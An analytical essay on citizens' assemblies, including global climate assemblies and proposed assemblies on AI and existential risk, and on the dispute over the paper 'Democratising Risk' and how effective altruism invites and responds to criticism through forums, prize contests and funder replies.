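In 2021 a coalition of civil-society groups held the first global citizens' assembly, which asked how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organisers used NASA data on where people live to draw 100 points on the globe, then recruited local organisations near each point to find participants. Democracy International's *Global Assembly* reports that 60 of the 100 members came from Asia and 17 from Africa, half were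 women, and 70 earned ten dollars a day or less. The organisers paid them to take part. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, and Global Assembly records that 98 finished.

Few international meetings resemble the world's population so closely, but 100 people can't include someone from every community. A country with 1% of the world's population, roughly Germany's share, has a 37% chance of getting no place in a random draw of 100. Germany did get a place in 2021, but a community of a few million people would almost certainly get none, even if it were the one most exposed to a disaster. The organisers hope to draw 1,000 points in future, which would reduce this problem but make discussion, translation and recruitment much harder.

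The members' opinions were also less diverse than their backgrounds. Nicole Curato and colleagues found that few members challenged an economic system based on growth, and few doubted that climate change was real. They think the experts may have narrowed the discussion. Many members compared the assembly to a classroom, saw the facilitators as teachers, and had little chance to question experts whose talks had been recorded in advance. Translation was uneven and some members had poor internet connections. Curato, who led the evaluation, had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so she had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

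The members' declaration called on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement. They presented it at the COP26 climate conference in November 2021 and, as Global Assembly notes, ratified the final version by majority vote on 18 December, about five weeks after the conference ended. No government commissioned the assembly, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the organisers wanted to build citizens' power independently of institutions. Curato and colleagues found that the assembly drew attention to a new way of making decisions and inspired its members to act, but struggled to influence negotiations.

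A second global assembly met from 17 January to 14 March 2026 to discuss food and climate change. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes how the organisers drew points on a map again, this time slightly favouring regions that climate change threatens. The 105 members met online for 14 three-hour sessions. They issued 22 calls to action, including one for at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice. Each call had at least 85% support. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions.

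These figures come from an article for Democracy Without Borders by Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, which helped to organise the assembly. He says nobody engineered the change in opinion. That may be true, but the assembly's question, printed in Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, asked how to feed everyone "while tackling the causes and impacts of climate change", which makes livestock an obvious target. The 29-point shift shows that people changed their minds, but not whether the discussion, the experts or the question caused it. The high level of agreement is also hard to interpret, because proposals that divide an assembly may drop out before the final vote.

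The organisers want the calls to influence the UN climate talks, and Wilson reports that a coalition including Brazil, which held the COP30 presidency, has endorsed this process. The press release *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* also announced a larger programme for over 100,000 people in 30 countries, with a goal of a million by 2028. More participants could make the process more representative, but won't by themselves persuade negotiators. After assemblies in the Amazon region presented their ideas at COP30, International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy, advised designers to make sure that policymakers take up the recommendations.

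### When the sponsor has a stake

Most recent public discussions of AI have had a sponsor with an interest in the subject. EPFL's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one that the Swiss university's AI centre organised in November 2025 with researchers at the University of Geneva. The organisers first surveyed 734 residents to find out what the public thought. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 40 people took part.

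The members made 20 proposals. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, they warned that AI shouldn't make decisions in ways that weaken individual choice or create dependency. They also wanted a Federal Office for AI that would secure long-term research funding. The members may well have thought of the funding proposal themselves, but it would benefit AI researchers, so an independent organiser would have made it more convincing.

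Companies have even more reason to choose a question that suits them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a discussion that Meta held with Stanford and companies including Microsoft and PayPal, among 503 people in India and the United States. The organisers asked participants how people should use AI agents and where they saw the most value in them. Those are sensible questions for a company designing a product, but both assume that people will use it. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute (2026) reports that more companies will join the next forum.

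We can still learn something from these forums about how people with different experience affect each other, whoever paid for the event. An earlier Meta forum, on AI chatbots, had 1,545 participants (Stanford CDDRL, *Science and Technology*). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who didn't use chatbots were much less willing than users to accept offensive ones, and that the gaps between them generally narrowed as both groups changed their minds.

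Citizens could take part through a permanent assembly that sets its own agenda. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society for the UK. If its members could choose their questions, a minister or company couldn't rule out an awkward one. The members would need to be replaced regularly, though, because lobbyists would otherwise learn whom to persuade.

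### Subjects that nobody has experienced

Members of France's climate assembly could draw on their own experience of driving to work or heating a house, but nobody has lived through an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people. An assembly on that subject would therefore depend much more on experts. The 2021 Global Assembly shows how easily this can lead to members being taught instead of discussing the issue. Experts could reduce the problem by debating one another in front of the members, so that members could see which claims were disputed.

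Giving citizens more time would help too. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and the federal government would buy only models that followed one of them. Choosing between finished documents is easier for non-specialists than writing one. But experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, and government officials would screen the candidates, so the council's independence would depend on people it didn't appoint.

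An assembly can also avoid technical questions it doesn't need to answer. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, is drawn to assemblies but thinks we should look closely at which AI questions suit them. Citizens don't need to know how to test an AI system to decide whether a company should need a licence to build one that might kill many people. But they can't decide whether a particular system is that dangerous unless somebody reliable has tested it.

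Secrecy is a harder problem. Members discussing engineered viruses don't need to know how to make one, so experts can describe its likely effects without explaining the method. But some estimates depend on evidence that only governments have seen, such as intelligence on another country's weapons. A few members could get security clearance, examine the evidence and tell the others whether the official summary was fair. The other members would still have to trust them, but that seems better than trusting only the officials.

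There may also be too little time for citizens to deliberate. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that if we had a few years, the right response to AI's risks would be in-person discussions in as many countries as possible, followed by a global citizens' assembly. But it warns that we may not have that long. The 2026 global assembly took about six months from the draw of locations to the final session, and AI companies can release several new models in that time. An assembly would therefore do better to set general rules than to judge particular systems.

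### How an assembly could rank five risks

Before a citizens' assembly can rank nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced AI, extreme climate change and supervolcanoes, someone has to choose those five risks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the list matters. Of 15 scenarios that American officials once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism. Britain's official assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Assembly members should therefore be able to add or replace risks.

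Specialists would then use the IDEA protocol to estimate, for each danger, the chance over the next century of a catastrophe that humanity recovers from and the chance of extinction. The members would decide how many times worse extinction is. Someone who counts only deaths, and expects the recoverable catastrophe to kill a fifth of humanity, would say five times. Someone who also cares about lost future generations might say a hundred. Each danger's score is the chance of a recoverable catastrophe plus the chance of extinction multiplied by that number. The probabilities in the table are invented.

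| Danger | Chance of recoverable catastrophe | Chance of extinction | Score if extinction is 5 times worse | Score if extinction is 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.05% | 4.25 | 9 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 0.1% | 3.5 | 13 |
| Advanced AI | 1% | 0.3% | 2.5 | 31 |
| Extreme climate change | 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.55 | 2.5 |
| Supervolcano | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.105 | 0.2 |

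Nuclear war ranks first with the lower weight and AI with the higher one, while climate change and supervolcanoes stay fourth and fifth. On these figures, AI ranks first if the members judge extinction to be more than 12 times as bad as the other catastrophe. They would therefore only need to agree on whether the weight was above or below 12, and could spend their time on that question instead of on supervolcanoes. The experts would have to repeat the calculation with their highest and lowest estimates, because a large enough disagreement about AI could affect the ranking more than anything the members decided.

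If the members preferred to rank the dangers directly, they would have to agree on a voting rule first. One member might rank war above AI and AI above pandemics, a second AI above pandemics and pandemics above war, and a third pandemics above war and war above AI. Two members would then put war above AI, two would put AI above pandemics, and two would put pandemics above war. No danger would beat both of the others, so a chair who set the order of the votes could choose the result.

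The assembly should rank remedies as well as risks, because the most serious risk isn't necessarily the best one to spend money on. Mengesha and colleagues suggest rating a government's capabilities, such as the ability to shut down a dangerous AI system, against many scenarios. The government then chooses a rule for ranking them, such as favouring those that help in most scenarios and rarely backfire, or insuring against the worst case. That choice depends on values, so citizens could make it. In a small trial, most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, but the researchers had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and did most of the rating themselves. If that result held up, a government could start on the top-ranked capabilities without waiting for an assembly.

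To find out whether the assembly had added anything, the organisers would need to survey its members before and after, along with two comparison groups, one that only read the briefing and one that did nothing. Suppose support for a measure rose by 29 points among the members, 20 among the readers and 4 in the group that did nothing. The discussion would account for 9 points of the members' rise, and a leaflet could have achieved another 16.

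Organisers could also run two assemblies with different experts and facilitators. If 60% of the public supports a proposal, support in a randomly chosen assembly of 100 people will usually fall between 50% and 70%, so small differences between the two wouldn't matter. But if one assembly ranked AI first by a wide margin and the other ranked it last, the rankings would reflect the organisers' choices more than the public's views.

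*Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support people expressed during discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinion later moved. The link was stronger when they justified their statements well, but not when their arguments were new. This is encouraging because it suggests that participants respond to reasons, but a good justification for a false claim might persuade them too.

Before the assembly met, the government could publish its own ranking of the five dangers and what it spent on each. A year later, anyone could check whether the ranking or the spending had changed.

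## What happened when the authors tried to publish?

Cremer and Kemp say that some senior colleagues tried to stop *Democratising Risk* from being published. They made this claim at the end of 2021, when they announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. They described private conversations without quoting them or naming anyone, so most of the evidence is what they and the people who replied chose to write in public.

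### The authors' account

In the post, Cremer and Kemp called it "the most emotionally draining paper we have ever written". They said they had lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators and mentors in quarrels over whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the authors they criticised would be upset.

The authors posted the 28th version of the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed it at their invitation rather than for a journal, and the authors had chosen about half of them as likely sceptics. Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, later recalled about 26 versions and 30 readers.

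Cremer and Kemp describe a mixed response from reviewers. Many effective altruists judged the paper on its arguments, disagreed politely and improved it. Others accused the pair of lacking rigour or having bad intentions. Some said that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that there was no techno-utopian approach. According to Cremer and Kemp, these same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Many were senior scholars, who said privately that criticising effective altruism's central figures could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

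The post reports that scholars were afraid of what funders might do, and adds, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Some people on the forum later wrote of threats to defund the authors, but the post doesn't report that any funder made one. The scholars had some reason to worry, since Open Philanthropy was a large funder of Cremer's own institute, and somebody responsible for colleagues' salaries could worry without being threatened.

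Cremer retold the story in a 2023 Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, where she called existential-risk studies a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". She wrote that she and her co-author had hoped the paper would make room for other approaches. The essay helps explain her motives, but it does not independently confirm her account.

In a later forum comment, Cremer said she still refused to name names because she wanted people to debate incentives and structures instead of individuals. That is a decent reason, but without names nobody can check the most serious claim, and the people it concerns can't give their side. In the table, "claimed" means only the authors have made the claim, and "confirmed" means another party or the public record supports it.

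| Statement | Standing |
|---|---|
| More than 20 people reviewed drafts, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics | Claimed, though one reviewer has confirmed that he saw a draft |
| The authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors | Claimed |
| Senior scholars tried to prevent publication | Claimed |
| Those scholars feared that funders would take offence | Claimed |
| Funders would have punished the authors | Unknown, and several funders denied it |
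| Émile Torres worked on an early draft | Confirmed |
| The reviewers who objected didn't know about Torres's part | Claimed |

### What the funders said

MacAskill, whose case for longtermism the paper criticises, replied while on holiday, having only skimmed the paper. He wrote that it pained him that people had discouraged the authors and that they'd had to worry about funding. He also offered to fund or otherwise encourage in-depth criticism of effective altruism, longtermism, or the practical conclusions people draw from them. He invited applications by e-mail and said he would try to consider suggestions by the end of January.

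A grant-maker whom Cremer addressed as Nick wrote that such criticism wouldn't count as "a black mark" against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision he made. A commenter from Open Philanthropy agreed, was glad the paper was out and thought it made some valid points. The commenter also said that whoever had warned the authors about funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which also makes grants, said they were interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas in the movement. Another commenter, who recommended grants, said they would count well-argued criticism of orthodoxy strongly in an applicant's favour.

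These replies are the best evidence that the funders had no policy of punishing critics. They were public, so an applicant who suspected otherwise could quote them back to the funders. But the funders wrote them after the paper was out, when retaliation would have been embarrassing, and each could speak only for their own decisions. They also couldn't know what the anxious scholars had believed a year earlier.

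A funder may also punish critics without meaning to. One commenter argued that people who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Others replied that it is hard to separate judging someone's work from disagreeing with its conclusions. A grant-maker who thinks a critic is wrong will probably also think the critic's next proposal is weak, while sincerely believing they hold no grudge.

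Several people on the thread thought that more funders would help. Suppose any one funder has a 50% chance of rejecting a good but unorthodox proposal. If three funders judge it independently, the chance that all three reject it is 12.5%, but if the other two trust the first one's judgement, it is still 50%. So the number of funders matters less than whether they judge proposals independently.

Cremer later wrote that effective altruists had "so far been kind towards me" since publication, and that they seemed to care very much that all arguments were heard. This is evidence against retaliation, at least in the period she was describing. She says her later proposals to MacAskill for institutional reform got no further than his team, which is disappointing but doesn't suggest that anyone punished her.

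### What critics said about the paper

The harshest popular reply came from a commenter called Rubi, now listed on the forum as Rubi J. Hudson. Rubi thought the paper was poorly argued because it took on too much, and would have preferred one on a single topic. In Rubi's view, it often asserted that a case against the techno-utopian approach existed, cited one or two papers and moved on. Rubi also found it hard to believe that no reviewer had defended differential technological development, and complained that the paper ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a say in a democracy. Rubi suggested that the "polemical" style was the main reason for the hostile reception, but this was a guess, since Rubi didn't claim to have seen the reviews.

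Cremer answered that the problems were connected, so a paper about one of them wouldn't have been a critique of the approach. She said she and Kemp were only pointing out unanswered questions and hidden assumptions, not arguing against the approach, and that people should read the paper somewhat like a research agenda. Rubi replied that pointing out bad assumptions is how one argues against something.

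Rubi had the stronger argument. A research agenda can leave questions open, but the paper's abstract states that existing approaches are "not yet fit for purpose", so readers could fairly expect the paper to address the main replies. Cremer did have a point when she complained that nobody holds the field's key texts to the same standard. Bostrom's papers are also wide-ranging, and few people in the field seem to have told him to narrow their scope.

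Other comments show how easily readers could mistake the paper's purpose. One commenter thought it argued for "degrowth", a deliberate reduction of economic activity. Another pointed out that it never mentions economic growth. A third quoted its remark that a long-term future without industrialisation needn't seem abhorrent to people who value virtue, freedom or equality, and objected that nearly half of children might die in such a future. Cremer said that the paper took no position on degrowth. That's true, but an author who calls such a future acceptable to some people without mentioning child deaths should expect readers to bring them up.

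Another commenter asked whether the paper's criticism of a homogeneous group of experts advising the powerful also applied to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose contributors are disproportionately educated Western men. Cremer replied that the paper never proposed replacing experts with citizens, and that many countries run citizens' assemblies on climate without trying to replace the panel. This addresses the worry about expertise but leaves open how diverse the experts need to be.

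The commenter who recommended grants used an example to illustrate the reply that people can want to prevent extinction without being total utilitarians. The example is somebody who wants 8 billion ordinary humans to live happily on Earth for the next 100,000 years, and who thinks a future person matters only 1% as much as a present one. About 10 trillion people would live in that time, if each lived for 80 years. At 1% each, they would count for as much as 100 billion present people, more than 12 times the number alive now. This person would want to prevent extinction almost as urgently as a transhumanist would.

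The example doesn't settle how much to sacrifice for that goal, which worried Cremer and Kemp more.

Cremer and Kemp reported that reviewers also disagreed about the tone, with some finding the paper a hostile attack and others thinking it beat around the bush. Cremer took the opposite complaints as a sign that they had struck a balance. But a paper can also draw both complaints by being too harsh in some passages and too vague in others.

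The only reviewer Cremer named in that exchange was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an existential-risk researcher. She wrote that he had called the paper polemical several times and had asked the authors both to concentrate on one section and to compare the techno-utopian approach with the alternatives. She thought that these requests conflicted and that following either would stop the paper being a critique. In these comments she criticised his advice but did not accuse him of trying to block publication.

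Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote only briefly, after an anonymous commenter mentioned him while speculating about who Rubi was. He said that he wasn't Rubi, didn't know who Rubi was and posted only under his own name. Rubi confirmed that they didn't know each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that he was on leave and hadn't read the current paper, which he imagined was "greatly improved from the draft I saw". It would be unfair to infer from this whether he was one of the scholars the authors had in mind.

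### The early draft with Torres

Some time after the post, a commenter reported that Torres had claimed on Twitter to have co-written the paper's "penultimate version". Torres and Beard had called the field's founding worldview "techno-utopian" in 2020. The commenter thought it deceptive that neither the paper nor the post mentioned Torres's claimed role, and asked whether it might explain the hostile reviews.

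Cremer wrote that Torres and Kemp had produced a very early draft and invited her to join them in December 2020. She found the arguments promising but wanted to rewrite the content and the tone. She and Kemp stopped working with Torres because they wanted to take the paper in another direction, Torres had already published large parts of the draft as a short book, and they expected the collaboration to be difficult. They removed the sections Torres had written and cited the book where they relied on it. According to Cremer, Torres agreed to this.

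Cremer confirms that Torres was an early co-author, but not that Torres co-wrote anything close to the final paper. She says nobody told her to drop Torres, though she allows that somebody might have told Kemp. She also admits that one reason for not sharing authorship was that many effective altruists reacted emotionally to Torres's name, and she didn't want them to dismiss the arguments because of it.

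None of this affects whether the paper's arguments are sound, but it could help explain the reviewers' reactions, because people might have responded more harshly to a paper co-written by someone who was publicly attacking longtermism. Cremer says that the reviewers she wrote about knew nothing of the early draft and were responding to an entirely different paper. If she is right, the co-authorship can't explain their behaviour, though they could still have disliked the citations of Torres. She also acknowledges that some of them may have mentioned Torres as an example of how a critic can lose opportunities.

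Cremer and Kemp should probably have disclosed the early draft in the forum post, even if it didn't belong in the paper. They were asking readers to judge the motives of unnamed reviewers, so readers needed to know about anything that might have influenced those reviewers. Cremer's reason for keeping quiet was understandable, and events partly bore it out, since commenters were soon arguing about Torres. But she and Kemp were holding something back because of how the community might react, which they had criticised others for doing.

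### Three explanations

There are three main explanations for what happened. Somebody may have suppressed the paper by using, or threatening to use, power over the authors. Reviewers may have thought the paper was bad and advised the authors not to release it, as reviewers often do. Or people may have censored themselves and urged the authors to do the same, although nobody had made any threats.

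The phrase "tried to prevent this paper from being published" fits all three. SSRN doesn't peer-review working papers, so no referee could have blocked the paper there. Whoever tried to stop it must have tried to influence the authors or their employers, and telling a colleague that a draft isn't ready is very different from telling her that her contract is at risk. Rubi asked what the phrase meant, whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined", and whether the criticised authors had retaliated. Cremer's reply discussed the paper but didn't address these questions.

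The explanations can also be true together. A scholar may wrongly believe that a funder will retaliate and, to protect the institute, pressure a junior colleague. The junior colleague then faces real pressure from someone who may write her references, even though the funder has threatened nobody. This reading best fits what Cremer and Kemp wrote, and it would mean that the funders' reassurances were honest but came too late to prevent the pressure.

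To show suppression, we would need messages that tied publication to some consequence, or evidence that someone asked an employer to intervene. Grant records could show whether funders later turned down critics more often than equally qualified applicants. One or two rejections would prove little, because most researchers are turned down at some point.

Cremer and Kemp say their reviewers were harder on views they disagreed with, holding advocates of democracy to a far higher burden of proof than advocates of differential technological development. They also report that the best predictor of a negative reaction was how strongly a reviewer identified with effective altruism, which would suggest that the objections weren't mainly about the arguments. This second claim is weaker evidence than it seems, because of how they chose their reviewers.

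Suppose they had 20 reviewers, and all ten of the likely sceptics disliked the paper while the other ten liked it. If eight of the sceptics and three of the others were effective altruists, then 8 of the 11 effective altruists would have disliked it, compared with two of the other nine reviewers. Being an effective altruist would look like a strong predictor of disliking the paper, even if the sceptics disliked it only because they already disagreed with it. The authors were right to seek out sceptics, but doing so makes the pattern harder to interpret.

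Critics may also mistake unexplained disagreement for suppression. On the same thread, the philosopher Michael Plant wrote that he had been urging the charity evaluator GiveWell since 2015 to consider mental health and self-reported happiness. He felt that its staff regarded him as a crank and hoped he would go away. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that he had examined the research in 2015, found serious problems with it and moved on to other subjects. Open Philanthropy had published only some notes of his conversations. Plant said it would have helped to hear the objections at the time.

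Self-censorship is the best supported of the three, although its extent is unknown. Cremer and Kemp say that many effective altruists thanked them privately for "standing in the firing line", and that some who agreed with them asked not to be named. Cremer and Kemp also considered publishing anonymously. An anonymous commenter on the thread thought open disagreement would probably destroy any chance of a job or grant from the movement's organisations. These accounts describe fear of punishment and don't show that anyone was punished.

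An anonymous survey could ask the field's researchers whether they had ever held back a criticism, what they expected to happen if they published it, and whether they knew of anyone it had happened to. If many had kept quiet but hardly any knew of a case, the funders' public assurances would be the right remedy, but they would not be enough if researchers could describe cases.

The most useful evidence about this episode is probably in the authors' files. They had comments on 28 drafts and could publish the relevant comments without the reviewers' names. Readers could then see whether the people who wanted to stop the paper wrote mainly about its errors or about its funders.

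## How does effective altruism invite criticism, and what does it do with it?

Cremer and Kemp argued with their reviewers in private, but effective altruism has public channels for criticism. Anyone can post an objection on its main discussion site, and since 2022 some of its organisations have paid people to find their mistakes. Critics have used these channels to change a few decisions about charities, but have had much less success with Cremer's goal of changing who makes the decisions.

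### Votes and pseudonyms

Critics can post for free on the Effective Altruism Forum, and they can use pseudonyms, which helps if they are worried about their careers. Users have tagged hundreds of posts as criticism of the movement. They can vote on a comment's quality and, separately, on whether they agree with it, so they can upvote a good objection without accepting it.

Some votes on the Effective Altruism Forum count much more than others, though. In *Doing EA Better*, a critique of over 20,000 words from January 2023, about ten anonymous effective altruists complained that a popular user's vote can count ten or even sixteen times as much as a newcomer's. Suppose thirteen newcomers each vote a comment up by one point, and two established users each vote it down by nine. The comment then has a score of −5 from fifteen votes, so another newcomer would probably conclude that five people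 liked it and ten disliked it, when thirteen liked it. The Forum also hides comments with very low scores.

The group wanted every user to have an equal vote. That would stop a few established users from hiding a critic's posts with downvotes, but it would also let anybody with enough friends or fake accounts hide the replies. A user in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list*, a thread from the same month, suggested letting each reader choose between weighted and equal votes. This seems better than using only one system, because readers could compare the two scores and see where newcomers and established users disagreed.

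### Paying for criticism

In 2022 a group of effective altruists held a Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, with help from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement. A red team attacks its own side's plans to find weaknesses. The organisers wanted people to find errors, test important ideas and set an example of good criticism. They received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

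Critics of particular organisations won $44,000, including $25,000 for Alex Bates, who wrote two essays on how GiveWell estimates the cost-effectiveness of charities. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of a well-known forecast of AI progress, and Lukas Gloor won the same for a new approach to population ethics. The organisers classified only two of the winning essays as broad criticism of effective altruism, and these won $5,000 each.

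This doesn't prove the judges avoided fundamental objections. One judge speculated that entries attacking the movement's foundations tended to make vaguer recommendations, because laying new foundations and working out what to do next are both a lot of work. Some of the movement's loudest critics didn't enter, perhaps because people who want it to disappear have little reason to improve it. The organisers excluded essays written before March 2022, so *Democratising Risk* wasn't eligible.

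The judges rewarded some awkward entries. They gave $5,000 to a list of failures at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had helped run the contest, and $1,000 to an essay attacking the contest itself. They also gave $1,000 each to Thorstad, for an essay about existential risk, and to a commenter who had argued against it.

But an entry much closer to Cremer and Kemp's concerns won nothing. It examined how GiveWell chooses its "moral weights", such as how much extra income is worth as much as saving a life, and recommended choosing them more democratically. At least one reader thought it deserved $5,000. The judges cast fewer than 800 votes on the 341 entries, so most can have had only two or three readers, and a good one could easily have missed a prize.

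GiveWell launched its own Change Our Mind Contest later that year, inviting critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates. Noah Haber, one of the winners, argued that GiveWell's way of choosing programmes favours those with the most uncertain estimates. Suppose ten charities each do 10 units of good per dollar, but GiveWell's estimates are typically off by about 3 units in either direction. The charity with the highest estimate will appear to do between 14 and 15 units on average, because it is the one GiveWell overestimated most. This exaggeration grows as the evidence gets worse.

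Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for evidence against its own priorities. In March 2023 it invited people to challenge its views on when AI might transform society and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose superforecasters had given much lower estimates of AI risk than Ord.

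### What the winners changed

The clearest change came from an entry that won only $1,000. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell had made too little allowance for how the benefits of deworming children fade over time. If a treated child earns an extra $100 a year as an adult for 40 years, the total gain is $4,000. If the yearly gain shrinks by 3% each year, the total is about $2,350.

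Alex Cohen of GiveWell agreed that the organisation should allow for more fading, though perhaps not as much as the entry suggested. He wrote that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. Plant, a philosopher, had felt that GiveWell's staff regarded him as a crank, but his persistence succeeded, at least on this subject.

The more expensive prizes are harder to connect with decisions. Bates rebuilt GiveWell's entire model and found small errors, but the judges weren't sure that GiveWell should recommend different charities as a result. He also found that settling moral disagreements would matter more in GiveWell's model than settling factual ones, which supports Cremer and Kemp's view that values are hard to separate from estimates.

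Nuño Sempere won $5,000 for arguing that the $200 million Open Philanthropy had spent on reforming criminal justice did less good than its spending on global health. But Open Philanthropy had already turned that programme into an independent organisation in 2021, so his essay can't have prompted that change.

Sempere also won $1,000 for a critique that he sent privately to the organisation it concerned. The judges asked him to report within 12 months on how the organisation had responded, or to publish the critique if it hadn't dealt with the main points. Security researchers often disclose software flaws to companies in a similar way. The arrangement is promising because the organisation can correct its mistakes without embarrassment but can't ignore them indefinitely.

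When a reader of the same announcement asked how Open Philanthropy's AI contest had affected its views, Schukraft replied that its staff held a range of opinions and that the winning entries hadn't changed the judges' views very much. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a funder can reasonably admire the best possible case for a mistaken conclusion without being persuaded by it.

It can be hard to tell whether a funder has good reasons for rejecting criticism or just won't listen. *Doing EA Better* suggested that organisations should announce, before they commission research, how they would respond to different results. Open Philanthropy could have said, for instance, that it would move a quarter of its AI budget elsewhere if a panel of outside experts put the risk below 1%. Outsiders could then have checked whether it kept its word.

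### Deep and shallow criticism

The same group thought effective altruists welcomed "shallow" critiques but resisted "deep" ones. Shallow critiques propose small technical changes and use insiders' language. Deep critiques suggest that the movement does something fundamentally wrong, attack its leading figures or their ideas, sound as though an outsider wrote them, or are political.

The prizes partly fit this pattern, but the distinction mixes what critics say with how they say it. Gloor questioned the standard way of thinking about population ethics, which many of the movement's arguments rely on, and he won a top prize, perhaps because he wrote like an analytic philosopher. Critics could get further by rewriting their essays, as Cremer and Kemp tried to do 27 times, if effective altruists object mainly to an outsider's style, but not if they object to the content.

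The group's best example is an essay written under the name Sven Rone. In September 2022, Rone warned that effective altruism relied too heavily on very rich donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had promised to give his fortune to the movement's causes (Carmichael, 2023, *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*). Rone thought this reliance gave the movement a reason to accept its donors' opinions, and that any scandal at FTX could damage the movement's reputation.

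Rone entered the essay in the criticism contest and won nothing. According to *Announcing a contest*, the prize money came from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. The winners were announced weeks before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. One judge had praised the essay in a comment as a near miss, so the panel hadn't ignored it. Rone had warned about conflicts of interest, not about stolen money. Still, judges spending a donor's money were badly placed to assess a warning about him, whatever their intentions.

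Fear for their careers probably also keeps some people from making deep criticism public. The group wrote anonymously for this reason. In her January 2023 Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer reports that a dozen effective altruists privately thanked her for speaking up or admitted that they were afraid to. Another person told her that they had tried to point out problems and "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". This person alleges an actual punishment, which goes further than the fears people described when *Democratising Risk* came out, but the claim rests on a single anonymous message that nobody can check.

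The physicist Michael Nielsen described a subtler obstacle, which he called "EA judo", in an essay that won $5,000. An outsider points out that some project does harm, and effective altruists reply that they want to do the most good, so the critic has helped them do effective altruism better. The reply is logical, but it defends only the aim of doing good, which few people oppose. The critic may have been objecting to the movement's actual institutions, which can stay the same even as their supporters welcome the criticism.

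*On Leif Wenar's absurdly unconvincing critique of effective altruism* argues that even if every claim in the philosopher's article were true, it would show only that some charities were bad in various ways. If that is all Wenar showed, the right response is to choose better charities. But if he also showed that people who rank charities from a distance will keep overlooking harm of this kind, a better ranking won't solve the problem.

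### Is the movement unusually open?

Defenders can point out that few charities or academic fields pay people to criticise them. Effective altruists have given prizes to critics of their largest funder, their central organisation and the way they respond to critics. This is strong evidence that they tolerate criticism. Cremer's complaint that they "kept everything that actually could have made a difference just as it was" is too sweeping, since GiveWell's correction could affect millions of dollars.

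A movement can also reject deep critiques because they are bad. A commenter on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* compared an attack by the philosopher Alice Crary with the work of other critics of capitalism. The commenter thought that such arguments failed on their merits, and denied that effective altruists were reacting to the critics' politics. That may well be true in some cases. Counting rejections can't show which explanation is right, because a closed-minded judge and a fair one would both reject a weak essay.

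A judge who had read 170 of the contest's entries wrote in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that most people made the same points, some of which dated from about 2011. The judge thought this might be because effective altruists don't respond to criticism, because critics don't read earlier critics, or because there are only a few natural objections to make. To find out, the judge planned an "EA Bug Tracker" that would record valid criticisms until somebody had dealt with them.

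This is a better idea than another contest because it would follow criticisms after the judging ended. A user who later asked in *Prizes for EA red teaming* whether the prizes would return understood that the contest had ended because FTX had funded it.

GiveWell could act on the criticism of its deworming estimate because its staff controlled the figure and could change it in a spreadsheet. There is no such simple fix for the complaint that a few donors and directors have too much power, because the people who would have to act on it would lose power.

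### Cremer's proposals

Cremer tried to get around this problem by going to the funders directly. When several of them said they would pay for criticism, she sent them a document called *EA Structural Reforms*, with two lists. The first contains reforms she was fairly sure about, such as protection for whistle-blowers, and she wanted the movement to hire somebody full-time to implement them. The second contains ideas that needed more study, such as giving journalists full access to the movement's institutions.

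Her most ambitious proposal was for effective altruists to make funding decisions collectively within five years. They would start with small amounts of money in a safe area and try several methods, each with a public discussion of the arguments followed by a vote. She mentioned quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same project uses more credits than the last. One vote uses one credit, two use four and three use nine, so people can show how strongly they feel about a project but then have fewer credits left for others. Experts would always have suitable weight. Meanwhile, randomly chosen effective altruists would review the decisions of an existing grant committee.

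The document's one serious weakness is that it gives funders a list of expensive changes and almost no argument for them. Cremer wrote that she had reasons for each proposal but would write them out only if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time. Her caution was understandable after 28 drafts of *Democratising Risk*.

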